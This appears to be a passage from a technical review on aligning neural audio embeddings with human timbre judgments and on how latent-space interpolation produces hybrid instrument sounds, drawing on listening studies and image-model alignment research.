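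A better test would leave out whole sounds and predict their ratings. A test that leaves out only individual pairs is easier to pass, because the remaining pairs still show roughly where each sound belongs. Accuracy can fall on new sounds, as it did when Siedenburg and colleagues applied their acoustic model of ordinary recordings to chimeras.

### Sorting notes into groups

Fitting would be safer with more data, and sorting is a quick way to collect it. Lostanlen and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people to group 78 isolated notes by timbre. Each person's groups show which of the 3,003 possible pairs they put together, and that is more pairs than listeners have rated in the entire benchmark. But sorting doesn't record whether two notes in different groups sound slightly or completely different.

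The researchers started from scattering features and fitted a metric with a method called large-margin nearest neighbours. It considers three notes at a time: a reference x, a note y from the same group, and a note z from another group. In its usual form, the loss for these three is

max(0, 1 + d(x, y)² − d(x, z)²)

If the squared distances are 2 to y and 2.5 to z, the loss is 0.5. Once the squared distance to z reaches 3, the loss is zero and the method stops moving z farther away. The loss therefore uses exactly the information that sorting provides, without requiring a particular distance for any pair.

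Listeners sometimes grouped notes from different instruments together or separated notes from the same one, so their groups didn't simply follow instrument or playing technique. A metric trained on instrument labels would therefore learn something different from what these listeners heard. The researchers also wanted a method that could adapt to an individual listener, which isn't possible with an average rating.

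### Building ratings into an autoencoder

A fitted metric changes how researchers measure an existing space, whereas Esling, Chemla–Romeu-Santos and Bitton (2018) changed the space itself in *Generative Timbre Spaces*. They wanted a space that could place new instruments, which a timbre map can't do, and turn any point into sound.

They pooled ratings from five studies, including those of Grey, Krumhansl, McAdams and Lakatos, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Twelve instruments had ratings for every pair, and these gave a single timbre map. The researchers then trained a variational autoencoder, the kind with a penalty that pulls embeddings toward a bell curve, on about 2,200 recordings of 11 instruments. They added another penalty, R:

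loss = reconstruction error + β × (departure from the bell curve) + α × R

The numbers α and β set the strength of the penalties. R compares two tables of neighbours. In the latent space, the share of sound i's neighbourhood that belongs to sound j is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. On the listeners' map, it is proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance there. R is large when these shares, p and q, disagree:

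R = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Because the two formulas differ, R does not push the latent distances to equal the listeners' distances. For a given sound, R is smallest when d² equals a constant plus log(1 + D²). Suppose two instruments are 1 and 2 away from a third on the listeners' map. If the nearer one is also 1 away in the latent space, R is smallest when the farther one is about 1.4 away, not 2. The distances stay in the same order, but large ones shrink relative to small ones. Rank-based alignment scores would not change as a result, but Shepard's law of generalization would give different predictions for the two sets of distances.

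Esling and colleagues report that distances in the trained space were very similar to those on the listeners' map. They also encoded instruments left out of training, and suggest that the space could predict how similar listeners would find them. They compared three ways of converting recordings into spectra, and one based on a Gabor transform gave both the closest match to the map and the best reconstructions. So matching listeners' judgments did not have to reduce sound quality, at least for copies of existing sounds.

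The training also applied the ratings to sounds that listeners hadn't judged. The recordings spanned each instrument's full range of pitch and loudness, but the penalty used a single position for all of an instrument's notes. Each point in the latent space also represents a single short slice of sound, so it can't show how a whole note starts (its attack). The ratings depend on the attack, so the network has to satisfy the penalty partly by recognizing instruments from their spectra.

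Acoustic measurements such as the spectral centroid changed smoothly over short distances in the space, but not linearly across the whole space. Equal steps between two instruments may therefore produce unequal changes in brightness, even when the distance between the instruments matches human judgments. The researchers dealt with this by choosing paths along which a measurement changed in the way they wanted.

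#### Formulas in place of listeners

Ratings are scarce and can't always be collected, so other researchers have used acoustic measurements that earlier listening tests linked to timbre. *Interpretable Timbre Synthesis using Variational Autoencoders Regularized on Timbre Descriptors* (2023), for example, uses spectral centroid and attack time, among others. These measurements can be computed for any recording, but a space organized around them can only reflect the parts of timbre they describe.

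*Evaluating Latent Space Structure in Timbre VAEs* (Cameron and Blackwell, 2026) compared three autoencoders trained on 1,771 electric guitar notes. The notes covered 23 pitches, and effects at four strengths gave them qualities matching 19 descriptive words. One autoencoder received only the spectra, another also received the words and the pitch, and the third received the pitch and seven calculated features, such as brightness, roughness and warmth.

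| Autoencoder | Compactness | Consistency across pitches | Separation of words at one pitch | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectra only | 0.0525 | 0.335 | 0.053 | 0.591 |
| With words | 0.0530 | 0.206 | 0.026 | 0.535 |
| With calculated features | 0.0630 | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.570 |

Cameron and Blackwell conclude that the calculated features gave a better organized space, but two of the improvements, in compactness and consistency, may be illusory. Compactness is 1/(1 + d̄), where d̄ is the average distance between notes that share a word, so shrinking the whole space raises the score. Shrinking the space also raises consistency, which is 1/(1 + σ), where σ measures the spread of distances. The autoencoder with calculated features had a d̄ about 18% smaller and a σ about 17% smaller than the one that received only spectra. Shrinking the space uniformly would produce almost exactly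 this result.

Separation and straightness don't depend on the size of the space. Separation improved but stayed close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Straightness compares the direct distance between an effect's weakest and strongest settings with the length of the path through the settings between them. It was slightly worse with the calculated features than without them, at 0.570, which means the path was 1.75 times as long as the direct route. Adding perceptual information to the training therefore did not make a steady increase in an effect follow a straighter line. The study had no listeners to judge the sounds.

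### What closer agreement does for image models

No study of timbre has enough data to show whether closer agreement with people makes a network more useful in general, but research on images does. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million judgments in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. A model that guessed would match a third of the choices, and even a perfect model would match only about 67%, because people disagree with each other.

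Networks that labelled photographs more accurately were hardly any better at matching people's choices (a correlation of 0.10). Larger networks weren't better either, and changing the design made little difference. The training data and task mattered much more. Among networks trained to match images with text, the more accurate ones tended to match people's choices less well.

The researchers then fitted a linear correction, W, which multiplies every embedding before the comparison. This is a form of metric learning, with WᵀW playing the role of M. They tested the correction on objects left out of the fitting, a check that is missing for the 17 timbre sets. After the correction, the networks trained on text or on very large image collections matched between 60% and 61.5% of choices. The same correction improved agreement with two other collections of judgments, in which people had arranged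 images on a screen. So for images, a fitted metric can generalize beyond the data used to fit it.

#### Retraining the network

A linear correction only reweights or combines what a network already represents. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), with a method called AligNet. They first fitted a correction to a large image network, using the odd-one-out judgments. They then used this corrected network, the teacher, to simulate judgments for a huge number of other photographs. Finally, they retrained a range of smaller networks to imitate the teacher's judgments, including its uncertainty. A penalty kept these networks close to their original state.

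To test the result, 473 people judged three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the networks picked the same odd one out as most people did.

| Kind of comparison | Before | After | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things in the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Finding a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

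The networks could exceed the scores in the last column because the majority's choice is more predictable than one person's. They improved most on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. Within categories, one network matched 62.9% of choices both before and after fitting.

AligNet also improved performance on tasks that didn't involve similarity judgments. When networks had to classify images after seeing one example of each class, performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. The networks also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, and did better on new varieties of familiar categories.

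This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the networks and measured the effect. But the retrained networks were trained to imitate a powerful teacher model, and some of the benefit may have come from other things the teacher had learned rather than from the human judgments. Retraining a network in the same way from an uncorrected teacher would separate these two effects. The researchers also caution that people's judgments contain contradictions and errors, so a perfect match isn't always desirable.

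#### The U-shaped result

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain why a closer match might sometimes make a model worse. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to this or to that?" If the two have different representations, some of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. When a share ε of the answers is wrong, each one carries

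C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information.

| Agreement | Information per answer | Answers needed for one useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees 90% of the time can learn as quickly as one who agrees 90% of the time, by reversing every answer. The worst case is 50% agreement, where the answers are no better than coin flips.

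Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks that best matched the judgments needed the fewest examples to learn new categories, and the worst-matching networks also tended to do better than those with a near-average match. The five networks that matched the judgments most often correctly labelled 45% of the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, compared with 18% for the five nearest the average and 30% for the five lowest. These relationships held after controlling for the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. But how well a network matched the judgments predicted only about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example.

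The experiment tests the theory less directly than it seems to. The theory puts the low point at 50% agreement with people, but the analysis measured how far each network's agreement was from the average. If the average network agreed with people well over half the time, the theory would predict that results improve steadily with agreement, starting from somewhat below the average. Also, networks of one design, BEiT, all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the good results at the low end of the U might reflect the strengths of that design rather than any benefit of disagreeing with people.

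In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models which of two everyday objects was more like a third. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training, while the number of parameters had little influence. Agreement with people was more closely related to scores on some standard ability tests than on others, and no test fully accounted for it. General ability is therefore a poor substitute for measuring this agreement directly.

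### Applying the image results to timbre

A linear correction can improve agreement with human judgments on new items, and this is the most transferable finding. It has some support in sound, where a linear adjustment closed part of the gap between networks and people for textures such as rain. Researchers could try it on timbre by fitting a few weights to most of the 21 sets and testing them on the rest. They would have to keep all copies of a repeated sound together, in either the fitting data or the test data, and use far fewer weights than ratings.

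AligNet's benefits are less likely to carry over in full. Its largest gains came from broad distinctions, whereas timbre experiments mostly involve fine distinctions among musical notes. The best layers may also differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 paper notes that final layers best matched people's choices among different objects, but middle layers of small networks best matched judgments of distorted copies of an image. Timbre ratings may be more like the judgments of distorted copies, which would fit the success of style embeddings taken from CLAP's early layers. AligNet also needed a good teacher model, which is hard to make from 2,614 ratings.

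Many of the better timbre models agree with listeners on about 70% of triplets. If the theory behind the U-shape applied exactly, raising this to 90% would cut the number of answers needed to learn a new sound to less than a quarter. But the theory treats errors as random. A network that always gives the attack too little weight makes the same kind of error repeatedly, and a few examples might be enough to correct it.

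Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that alignment predicted less about images that were unlike the ones people had judged. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and weaker still for handwritten digits, so results from photographs are a weak basis for predictions about clarinets. Agreement with people about instrument notes could help a program find more "woody" sounds from three examples, but it may not help the same network recognize speech. Researchers could test the first possibility by comparing the program's choices before and after fitting a metric to people's ratings, using a metric fitted to shuffled ratings as a control.

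A linear correction has a more basic limit for generating sounds. It keeps straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle. In the earlier example, the point halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 3) is (1, 1.5). Counting brightness four times as heavily in d² is the same as doubling the brightness axis, which moves the second sound to (4, 3) and the midpoint to (2, 1.5). Using the original decoder requires halving the brightness value again, which gives (1, 1.5) and the same sound as before. The alignment score can therefore rise from poor to perfect without changing any sound along the straight path between two instruments. Changing those sounds requires a different path or a different decoder.

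## How a point between two embeddings becomes a sound

A musician can use an autoencoder to make a sound between a clarinet and a trumpet by encoding a note from each, choosing a path between the two embeddings and decoding points along it. Alignment scores compare distances between existing sounds, so they apply only to the ends of the path. The sounds in between also depend on the path chosen and on the decoder.

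### Choosing a path

The simplest path is a straight line. If a and b are the embeddings of the endpoints, the point a fraction t of the way along is

z(t) = (1 − t) a + t b

At t = 0.5 the formula gives the average of the two embeddings. Many models embed a recording as a series of short windows, and the formula then applies to each window. In *Timbre Latent Space*, Caillon, Bitton and colleagues (2020) interpolated between two recordings this way while letting t change as the sound played. In their example, the spectral centroid and the bandwidth (how widely the energy spreads across frequencies) moved smoothly from the first recording's values to the second's. A fixed t gives a single hybrid note instead, and several fixed values give a series of hybrids.

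Straight lines can cause trouble when a decoder has learned from random points whose coordinates each follow a standard bell curve. Nearly all such points lie at about the same distance from the origin. With 128 coordinates, that distance is about 11.3 (√128), and two random points are almost at right angles to each other. Their average is only about 8 from the origin. Random points practically never fall that close, so the decoder has had no practice there. Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead:

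z(t) = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] a + [sin(tω) / sin ω] b

Here ω is the angle between a and b. If a and b are at right angles, the midpoint is 0.71a + 0.71b, which is still 11.3 from the origin. But an encoder's embeddings may have quite different lengths, and then there is less reason to prefer the arc.

Fitting a space to listeners' ratings can change the sounds along an arc, but it won't necessarily improve them. If someone stretches one axis and has the decoder undo the stretch, the sounds along a straight path stay the same, but those along an arc change because ω changes. For the embeddings A = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1) from the first example, the arc's midpoint is (1.08, 0.54). Stretching the second axis by a factor of four, interpolating and undoing the stretch moves the midpoint to (1.27, 0.63).

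Diffusion models generate sound by gradually removing noise, and both the starting noise and the embeddings that guide its removal can be interpolated. In *SoundMorpher*, Niu, Zhang and Martin (2024) used AudioLDM2, a diffusion model that turns text into audio. For each of two recordings, they searched for the conditioning embeddings (the numbers that normally carry the text's meaning) that would best reproduce it. They also ran the noise removal backwards to find the starting noise for each recording. To make a hybrid, they interpolated the conditioning embeddings along a straight line and the noise along an arc, then let the model generate the sound. Because the hybrid depends on both interpolations, it isn't obvious which distances an alignment score should test.

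Any path between two embeddings starts and ends at the decoder's copies of the recordings, which can differ from the originals. In *A Semantic Timbre Dataset for the Electric Guitar*, Cameron and Blackwell (2026) asked 20 people to rate how closely an autoencoder's copies of guitar notes resembled the originals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Notes with a shimmering effect averaged 4.96, but notes with the strongest stuttering effect averaged 2.20, so a path toward one of those stuttering notes would end at a poor copy of it.

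### Why equal steps can sound unequal

Suppose the path moves through latent space at velocity ż, which is b − a for a straight line. The decoder's Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each part of the output changes when each latent number changes slightly. The sound therefore changes at the rate Jż. Listeners notice some changes more than others, so a perceptual metric, G, weights them. The perceived rate of change is

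√(żᵀ Jᵀ G J ż)

For example, suppose two features, brightness and attack, describe the output, and G weights squared differences in attack four times as heavily as those in brightness. Suppose also that at one point on the path, the decoder changes brightness at a rate of 4 and attack at a rate of 1. The perceived rate is then √(4² + 4 × 1²), or about 4.5. If brightness changes at a rate of only 0.5 farther along, with the same ż and the same change in attack, the perceived rate falls to √(0.5² + 4 × 1²), or about 2.1. The same small latent step would therefore sound about twice as large at the first point as at the second.

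The product JᵀGJ serves the same purpose as the table M in metric learning, except that JᵀGJ changes from point to point. It also avoids the problem of stretched axes, because it depends on the sounds the decoder produces. G is difficult to find because most timbre ratings compare clearly different notes, whereas G describes the smallest changes along a path.

With a single latent number z that runs from 0 to 1, the perceived position between the endpoints might follow an S-shaped curve:

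p(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(z − 0.5)))

| Equal steps in z | Perceived position | Equal perceived steps | z needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly 99% of the change in the sound falls between z = 0.25 and z = 0.75. The sound changes about 38 times as fast at the midpoint as at z = 0.25. A musician who moves a slider from one end to the other will hear almost no change, then an abrupt switch, then almost no change again. The sound at z = 0.5 is halfway between the endpoints only because the curve is symmetrical about that point. If the curve's centre were at 0.7, the sound at z = 0.5 would be less than 2% of the way to the second endpoint.

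In real decoders, small steps of the same size can change the sound by very different amounts. In *Sound Model Factory*, Wyse, Kamath and Gupta (2022) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random points into sounds and another is trained to distinguish them from real recordings. They found that small steps had little effect near points that decode to realistic sounds, but that there was sometimes a boundary between such regions where a small step changed the sound a lot. This fits how a GAN is trained, since the second network penalizes sounds that don't resemble the training recordings, and few recordings sound like something between a clarinet and a trumpet.

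The jump could also come from the listener. If people hear instruments as categories, an acoustically even series might still sound like a clarinet up to some point and a trumpet after it. In the formula, this would appear in G instead of J. Placing the points closer together around the jump would even out the steps in both cases, but only a better decoder could remove a jump that comes from J.

Re-spacing the points requires some estimate of perceived position. Niu and colleagues used spectrograms, with frequency and energy on scales that roughly follow human hearing. If d₀ and d₁ are the distances from a hybrid's spectrogram to those of the first and second endpoints, its estimated position is

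p = d₀ / (d₀ + d₁)

To find a hybrid a quarter of the way along, their program tries the middle of the path, checks whether p is above or below 0.25, and keeps halving the remaining interval until p is close enough to 0.25.

This can even out the steps but doesn't keep the hybrids close to the two instruments. If the endpoints are 10 apart, a hybrid at a distance of 5 from each has p = 0.5, but so does one at a distance of 50 from each, which may resemble neither instrument. The search also relies on p rising steadily along the path, which the decoder doesn't guarantee.

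### What makes a hybrid acceptable

In 2012 Marcelo Caetano and Osaka proposed three criteria for judging morphs, and most later work uses them. Correspondence means the morph combines matching parts of the two sounds. *Sobolev Norms in Neural Embeddings Measure Audio Morphing Regularity* (Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a violin and a flute, whose attacks should blend with each other and not with the sustained part of the other note. Intermediateness means listeners hear the morph as lying between the two sounds. Smoothness means a series of morphs changes by equal perceived amounts, so it doesn't apply to a single morph.

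A musician would probably add that the result should sound natural, without noise or distortion from the decoder, and that it should sound like one thing. Caetano (2022), in *Musical Instrument Sound Analysis, Transformation, and Resynthesis in the Sound Morphing Toolbox*, also requires a morph to fuse into a single percept, and notes that mixing or crossfading two sounds is usually not enough. Each of these qualities can be missing while the others are largely present:

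| Quality | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Correspondence | A violin's attack blends with the middle of a flute note |
| Intermediateness | A path from clarinet to trumpet passes through a flute sound |
| Smoothness | Every hybrid lies between the endpoints, but nearly all the change comes in one step |
| Naturalness | The halfway note has a buzz that neither instrument has |
| Being heard as one sound | The clarinet and the trumpet seem to play together |

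How much naturalness matters depends on the purpose. An electronic music composer may want a sound that no real object could make, while someone designing a playable instrument may not.

The specificities in the 1995 timbre map, which are peculiarities of individual sounds that the shared dimensions don't capture, make it harder to define a sound midway between two others. The imitation clarinet and trombone were about 3.4 apart when their specificities were included. By the same formula, a hybrid halfway between them on the three shared dimensions, with neither sound's specificities, would be 2.7 from the clarinet and 1.7 from the trombone. It would sound closer to the trombone, and the route through it would be almost 30% longer than the direct one. A true midpoint would have to keep half of the clarinet's hollowness and half of whatever is peculiar to the trombone. A decoder that smooths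 away unusual details would miss that midpoint, even if it got brightness and attack exactly right.

### Interpolating tones without a neural network

Researchers made hybrid instrument tones long before neural networks could. In *Evaluation of Interpolation Strategies for the Morphing of Musical Sound Objects*, O'Reilly Regueiro (2010) writes that people generally regard Grey and Gordon's exchanges of spectral envelopes as the first sound morphs in the literature. Caetano would call them cross-synthesis, because each tone took on another's entire envelope and the result had no intermediate features.

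The classic method represents a note as a set of partials, the separate vibrations that make up its sound. Caetano's toolbox first stretches or shortens the two notes to the same duration. It then tracks the frequency and strength of each partial over time and pairs the partials of one note with those of the other. Finally, it averages each pair and rebuilds a note from the averages. The Loris software also interpolates how noisy each partial is (CERL Sound Group, *Sound Morphing Using Loris*).

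Morphing differs from a crossfade because it pairs the partials of the two notes. Suppose the third partial is at 900 Hz in one note and 930 Hz in the other. The halfway morph has one partial at 915 Hz, while an equal mix has both, so listeners may hear two notes slightly out of tune. If the notes have exactly the same pitch, start together and have no vibrato, the difference between mixing and morphing shrinks because the partials already coincide. Tests on steady tones at a single pitch therefore make it easy for the two notes to fuse into one sound.

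Pairing doesn't always work either. O'Reilly Regueiro warns that listeners may still hear the result as a mixture, and recommends interpolating features that matter to perception. *Sound Morphing by Feature Interpolation* (Caetano and Rodet, 2011) also interpolates features. The midpoint depends on the scale used for each feature. Suppose one note takes 5 milliseconds to reach its peak and another takes 100. Their ordinary average is 52.5 milliseconds, but on the logarithmic scale that fits timbre maps best, that is 78% of the way from the faster note to the slower one. The midpoint on that scale is about 22 milliseconds.

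Primavera (2012) complains more broadly that equal changes to the parameters of a partial-based model do not produce equal changes in what people hear. Caetano's European project MORPH had a more favourable result with orchestral instruments. Listeners rated the dissimilarity of pairs of original and morphed notes, and the researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map and see where the morphs fell. The European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, *From Timbre Perception to the Creative Exploration of Musical Instrument Sound Morphing*, reports that a relatively simple method produced morphs that were intermediate and perceptually linear.

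The two results may be compatible, since Primavera worked on percussion, and this kind of model is poorly suited to its noisy sounds. The MORPH result also counts against the idea that listeners' categories always produce a jump between instruments. But the summary omits the number of listeners and any measure of how far the morphs strayed from a straight line. Ratings of whole notes also can't show that the morphs sounded natural.

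### Re-spacing the points in a GAN

Wyse and colleagues ran one of the few listening tests of paths through a neural network's latent space. Their network, a GAN, has no encoder to turn a recording into a latent point. A sound designer can search for the point that best reproduces a recording, but the researchers found that one or two hundred random outputs usually include sounds similar to much of the training data. The designer listens to these and chooses four as the corners of a grid. A program then moves the grid's other points to make the spectrogram differences between neighbouring sounds more even, which places more points around the boundaries, where the sound changes fastest.

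The GANs were trained on two collections, one of 6,164 brass and reed notes and the other of 6,580 noisy electronic textures. For the listening test, 20 sounds along a path were joined into a clip of 13 to 15 seconds, once with the original spacing and once with the adjusted grid. Forty people recruited online heard both clips and chose which was more direct and which had more even steps.

| Question | Brass and reed notes (520 trials) | Textures (840 trials) |
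|---|---|---|
| Adjusted path more direct | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Adjusted path more even | 59.4% | 60.5% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. If the trials were independent, even the smallest of these preferences would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Each person contributed about 34 trials on average, so the trials weren't independent, but a preference in all four cases is still hard to attribute to chance. The preference is modest, since people chose the unadjusted path in about two trials out of five.

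The answers about directness are puzzling for the instrument notes. The researchers kept points along the edges of that grid on the lines between the corners. If a tested path ran along an edge, the adjustment could change its spacing but not its route, and people may have called it more direct only because its steps were more even. For the textures, the researchers fixed only the corners, so the route could also change.

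Spectrogram distance was useful here, although it did poorly on Tian and colleagues' benchmark. These results are compatible because a measure can rank quite different instruments badly and still detect where a sound changes quickly.

The instrument notes had no attacks because the researchers kept only the middle second of each recording. The participants also chose between two paths without saying whether either was good. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted paths still weren't uniform.

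### Sorting hybrids of guitar sounds

Cameron and Blackwell tested whether listeners could tell where a hybrid lay on the path between embeddings. Their autoencoder gives each guitar note an embedding of 128 numbers. They took one note with three effects (fuzzy, shimmering and thin), drew straight lines between the embeddings, and decoded five points on each line into sound. The 20 people who had rated the copies then placed these sounds in a triangle with the three original sounds at its corners. Eighteen had musical training, and eight played the guitar.

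The participants' average placements had a Kendall correlation of 0.879 with the true positions. If there were no ties, about 94% of pairs of sounds were in the right order. Random placements would almost never do so well (p < 0.001). Most mistakes put a sound one position away from its true one.

This is good evidence that these hybrids sound intermediate, but the correlation uses the average answers of 20 people, which are usually more accurate than one person's. The researchers also chose effects that the autoencoder reproduced especially well. Its copies of those effects averaged between 4.71 and 4.96 out of 5, while its copies of the stuttering, tight and wah-wah effects averaged less than 3. Hybrids of those three effects might have been much harder to place.

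The right order is also weak evidence of the other qualities. A crossfade from the fuzzy note to the thin one would contain steadily less fuzz, so people could probably put its sounds in order too. The test had no crossfades for comparison. The steps could also be very uneven: in the S-shaped example, a listener with perfect hearing would order all five sounds correctly even though two of the four steps contain nearly all the change.

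### Sounds with different timing

Two sounds are hardest to match up when they have different events at different times. Dixit, Park and colleagues studied this in *Learning Perceptually Relevant Temporal Envelope Morphing* (2025), using series of short 440 Hz tones. Twenty listeners heard two series and then a proposed morph between them, and rated from 0 to 5 how appropriate the morph was. Some morphs averaged the two series, so if one had four tones and the other eight, the morph had six. Others stayed much closer to one series, or played the two series one after the other.

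| What differed | Average | Closer to one series | One after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tones | 4.30 | 3.40 | 2.75 |
| Spacing of tones | 4.20 | 3.30 | 3.80 |
| Starting time | 4.35 | 3.40 | 3.45 |

In every case, the average scored reliably higher than the version closer to one series. It scored reliably higher than the two series played in succession only for the number of tones. The result for starting time was borderline (p < 0.1), and the difference for spacing could be due to chance. For the number of tones, the version closer to one series had five tones instead of six, and that one-tone difference lowered its score by nearly a point.

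The researchers had shown the listeners visual examples and explained that a morph has features of both sounds, which may have encouraged them to favour averages. They also report good agreement between listeners, with a reliability of 0.77, but that figure is for the average of all 20. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14 between two individuals, lower than the 0.3 for musicians comparing chimeras with recordings. People can prefer midpoints on average and still disagree a lot about which hybrids are acceptable.

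The researchers generated all these test sounds with explicit rules, without a neural network. They then trained an autoencoder on the loudness curves of everyday recordings, with 64 numbers per curve, and found that interpolating between its embeddings gave nearly the same result as mixing the sounds. If one sound has a click at the start and another has a click 3.6 seconds later, mixing them equally gives two weaker clicks. The listeners' preferences suggest that the midpoint should instead be one click at 1.8 seconds. An autoencoder can reproduce both originals and still decode the midpoint between their embeddings as two clicks, because a reconstruction loss doesn't constrain what the points between embeddings decode to.

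To correct this, Dixit and colleagues trained another network on 100,000 artificial examples of the averages listeners had favoured. When number, spacing, starting time and loudness all differed, the network's typical error was 0.098, against 0.118 for plain latent interpolation and 0.121 for mixing. When only one property differed, it was barely better than mixing overall (0.062 against 0.063), although it did clearly better on starting time. These errors measure distance from the researchers' rule, and no listeners rated the network's hybrids, so it isn't known whether people would prefer them.

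### Tests of diffusion models

Timing causes similar problems for diffusion models, which can make more realistic sounds. Niu and colleagues report abrupt transitions when one sound is continuous and the other contains a lot of silence. Their search for evenly spaced steps doesn't prevent this because it can only choose among the sounds on the path, and the path may contain nothing between a steady sound and separate barks.

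They relied on automatic measures instead of a listening test. One of these, CDPAM, did poorly at matching listeners' ratings of instrument notes. *Smorph* (2026) describes a newer diffusion system that uses temporal structure as a separate guide while the timbre changes, and compares it with crossfading in objective experiments. *Guitar Tone Morphing by Diffusion-based Model* (2025) used 20 pairs of clips for each task. One of its methods interpolates along an arc between embeddings from the autoencoder Music2Latent, without text prompts or further training. Music2Latent would be a good model for testing both questions at once, because its distances matched listeners' timbre ratings comparatively well and its decoder can turn the points in between into sound.

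Experimenters can test fusion directly just by asking people what they hear. In *Mix2Morph* (2026), 25 listeners labelled each generated sound as a morph, a mix or a single concept.

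## Whether similarity measures predict which in-between sounds listeners accept

A model's alignment score might predict whether people will accept the sounds between two instruments, and so might a measure of the path between them. A program calculates the path measure from the sounds the decoder produces along the way. The alignment score is more convenient because calculating it doesn't require generating any sounds, but it can miss everything between the endpoints.

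### Two decoders with the same score

Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent number, z, and its encoder places a clarinet note at 0 and a trumpet note at 1. Decoder A produces sounds with brightness 2 + 4z, and decoder B produces sounds with brightness 2 + 4z + 8 sin(πz).

| z | Brightness from decoder A | Brightness from decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clarinet) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
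| 0.75 | 5 | 10.7 |
| 1 (trumpet) | 6 | 6 |

Both decoders reproduce the two instruments perfectly. They share an encoder, so the distances between recordings and the alignment score are the same for both. But decoder A's halfway sound lies between the instruments, while decoder B's is twice as bright as the trumpet.

Testing more recordings doesn't remove the problem, because the sine could be replaced with a curve that is zero at every recording's position and large elsewhere. Real decoders are more constrained, since they learn from thousands of recordings and their output tends to change gradually. They are least constrained where recordings are scarce, as they often are between two instruments.

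A high alignment score therefore can't guarantee that listeners will accept the hybrids, but it could still predict whether they will. Training that arranges sounds as listeners do might also tend to produce decoders that turn the points between those sounds into acceptable hybrids, though only experiments can show whether it does.

Research on images gives some reason for doubt. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, point out that researchers usually compare networks using images that are far apart, and that networks which agree on these can respond very differently to small changes. They measure a network's sensitivity to a small change ε as

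√(εᵀ Jᵀ J ε)

where J describes how much the embedding changes when each part of the input changes slightly. This resembles the earlier formula for perceived change along a path, except that J now belongs to the encoder.

In a 2017 experiment, Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to people's ratings of image quality, and the models fitted the ratings equally well. They then calculated which small changes to an image each model predicted would be most and least noticeable. These changes differed a lot between models, and so did people's judgments of how severe they were. A morph is a series of fairly small changes, so two audio models with equal alignment scores could similarly disagree about how noticeable those changes are.

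### Sounds that match for a network but not for people

An embedding usually doesn't identify a single sound, because many different sounds can have nearly the same embedding. At points between the embeddings of two sounds, the reconstruction loss doesn't determine which of the possible sounds the decoder produces.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows how different such sounds can be. A model metamer is a sound or image that produces almost the same activity as another at some stage of a network. To make one, the researchers repeatedly adjusted white noise until the network responded to it as it did to a natural recording at that stage. They did this with two networks trained to recognize spoken words, then asked 20 people to pick the word in the middle of each two-second clip from a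 list of 793.

Listeners could recognize metamers made from early stages. Those made from late stages mostly sounded like noise, although the network still identified them as the original words. The late stages therefore represent a spoken word and a noise-like sound almost identically. An alignment score based on ordinary recordings would not reveal this, because the test would not include such sounds.

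The researchers also checked whether a conventional score, how well a network predicts activity in the human auditory cortex, could have predicted the problem. Across 17 versions of the auditory networks, the correlation between this score and how well people recognized the metamers was −0.06. In the brain region most responsive to speech it was 0.58, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08). Scoring the networks with representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead led to similar conclusions.

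This is indirect evidence that a standard score can fail to predict what generated sounds are like. The score measured agreement with brain activity, not similarity ratings, and the task was recognizing words, which depends much more on the order of sounds than judging the timbre of a steady note does. The researchers also searched for any sound that would match, whereas a decoder has learned to produce sounds like its training recordings, so it is less likely to output noise.

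Some of the mismatch seems avoidable. Feather and colleagues made metamers more recognizable by training the networks on small changes designed to fool them, although late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural sounds. They also found that metamers people couldn't recognize were usually unrecognizable to other networks, which means much of the problem was specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) takes advantage of this by optimizing images to match several networks at once, which made them easier for people to recognize. A developer who judged morphs with several unrelated embeddings might likewise catch faults that a single embedding would not reveal.

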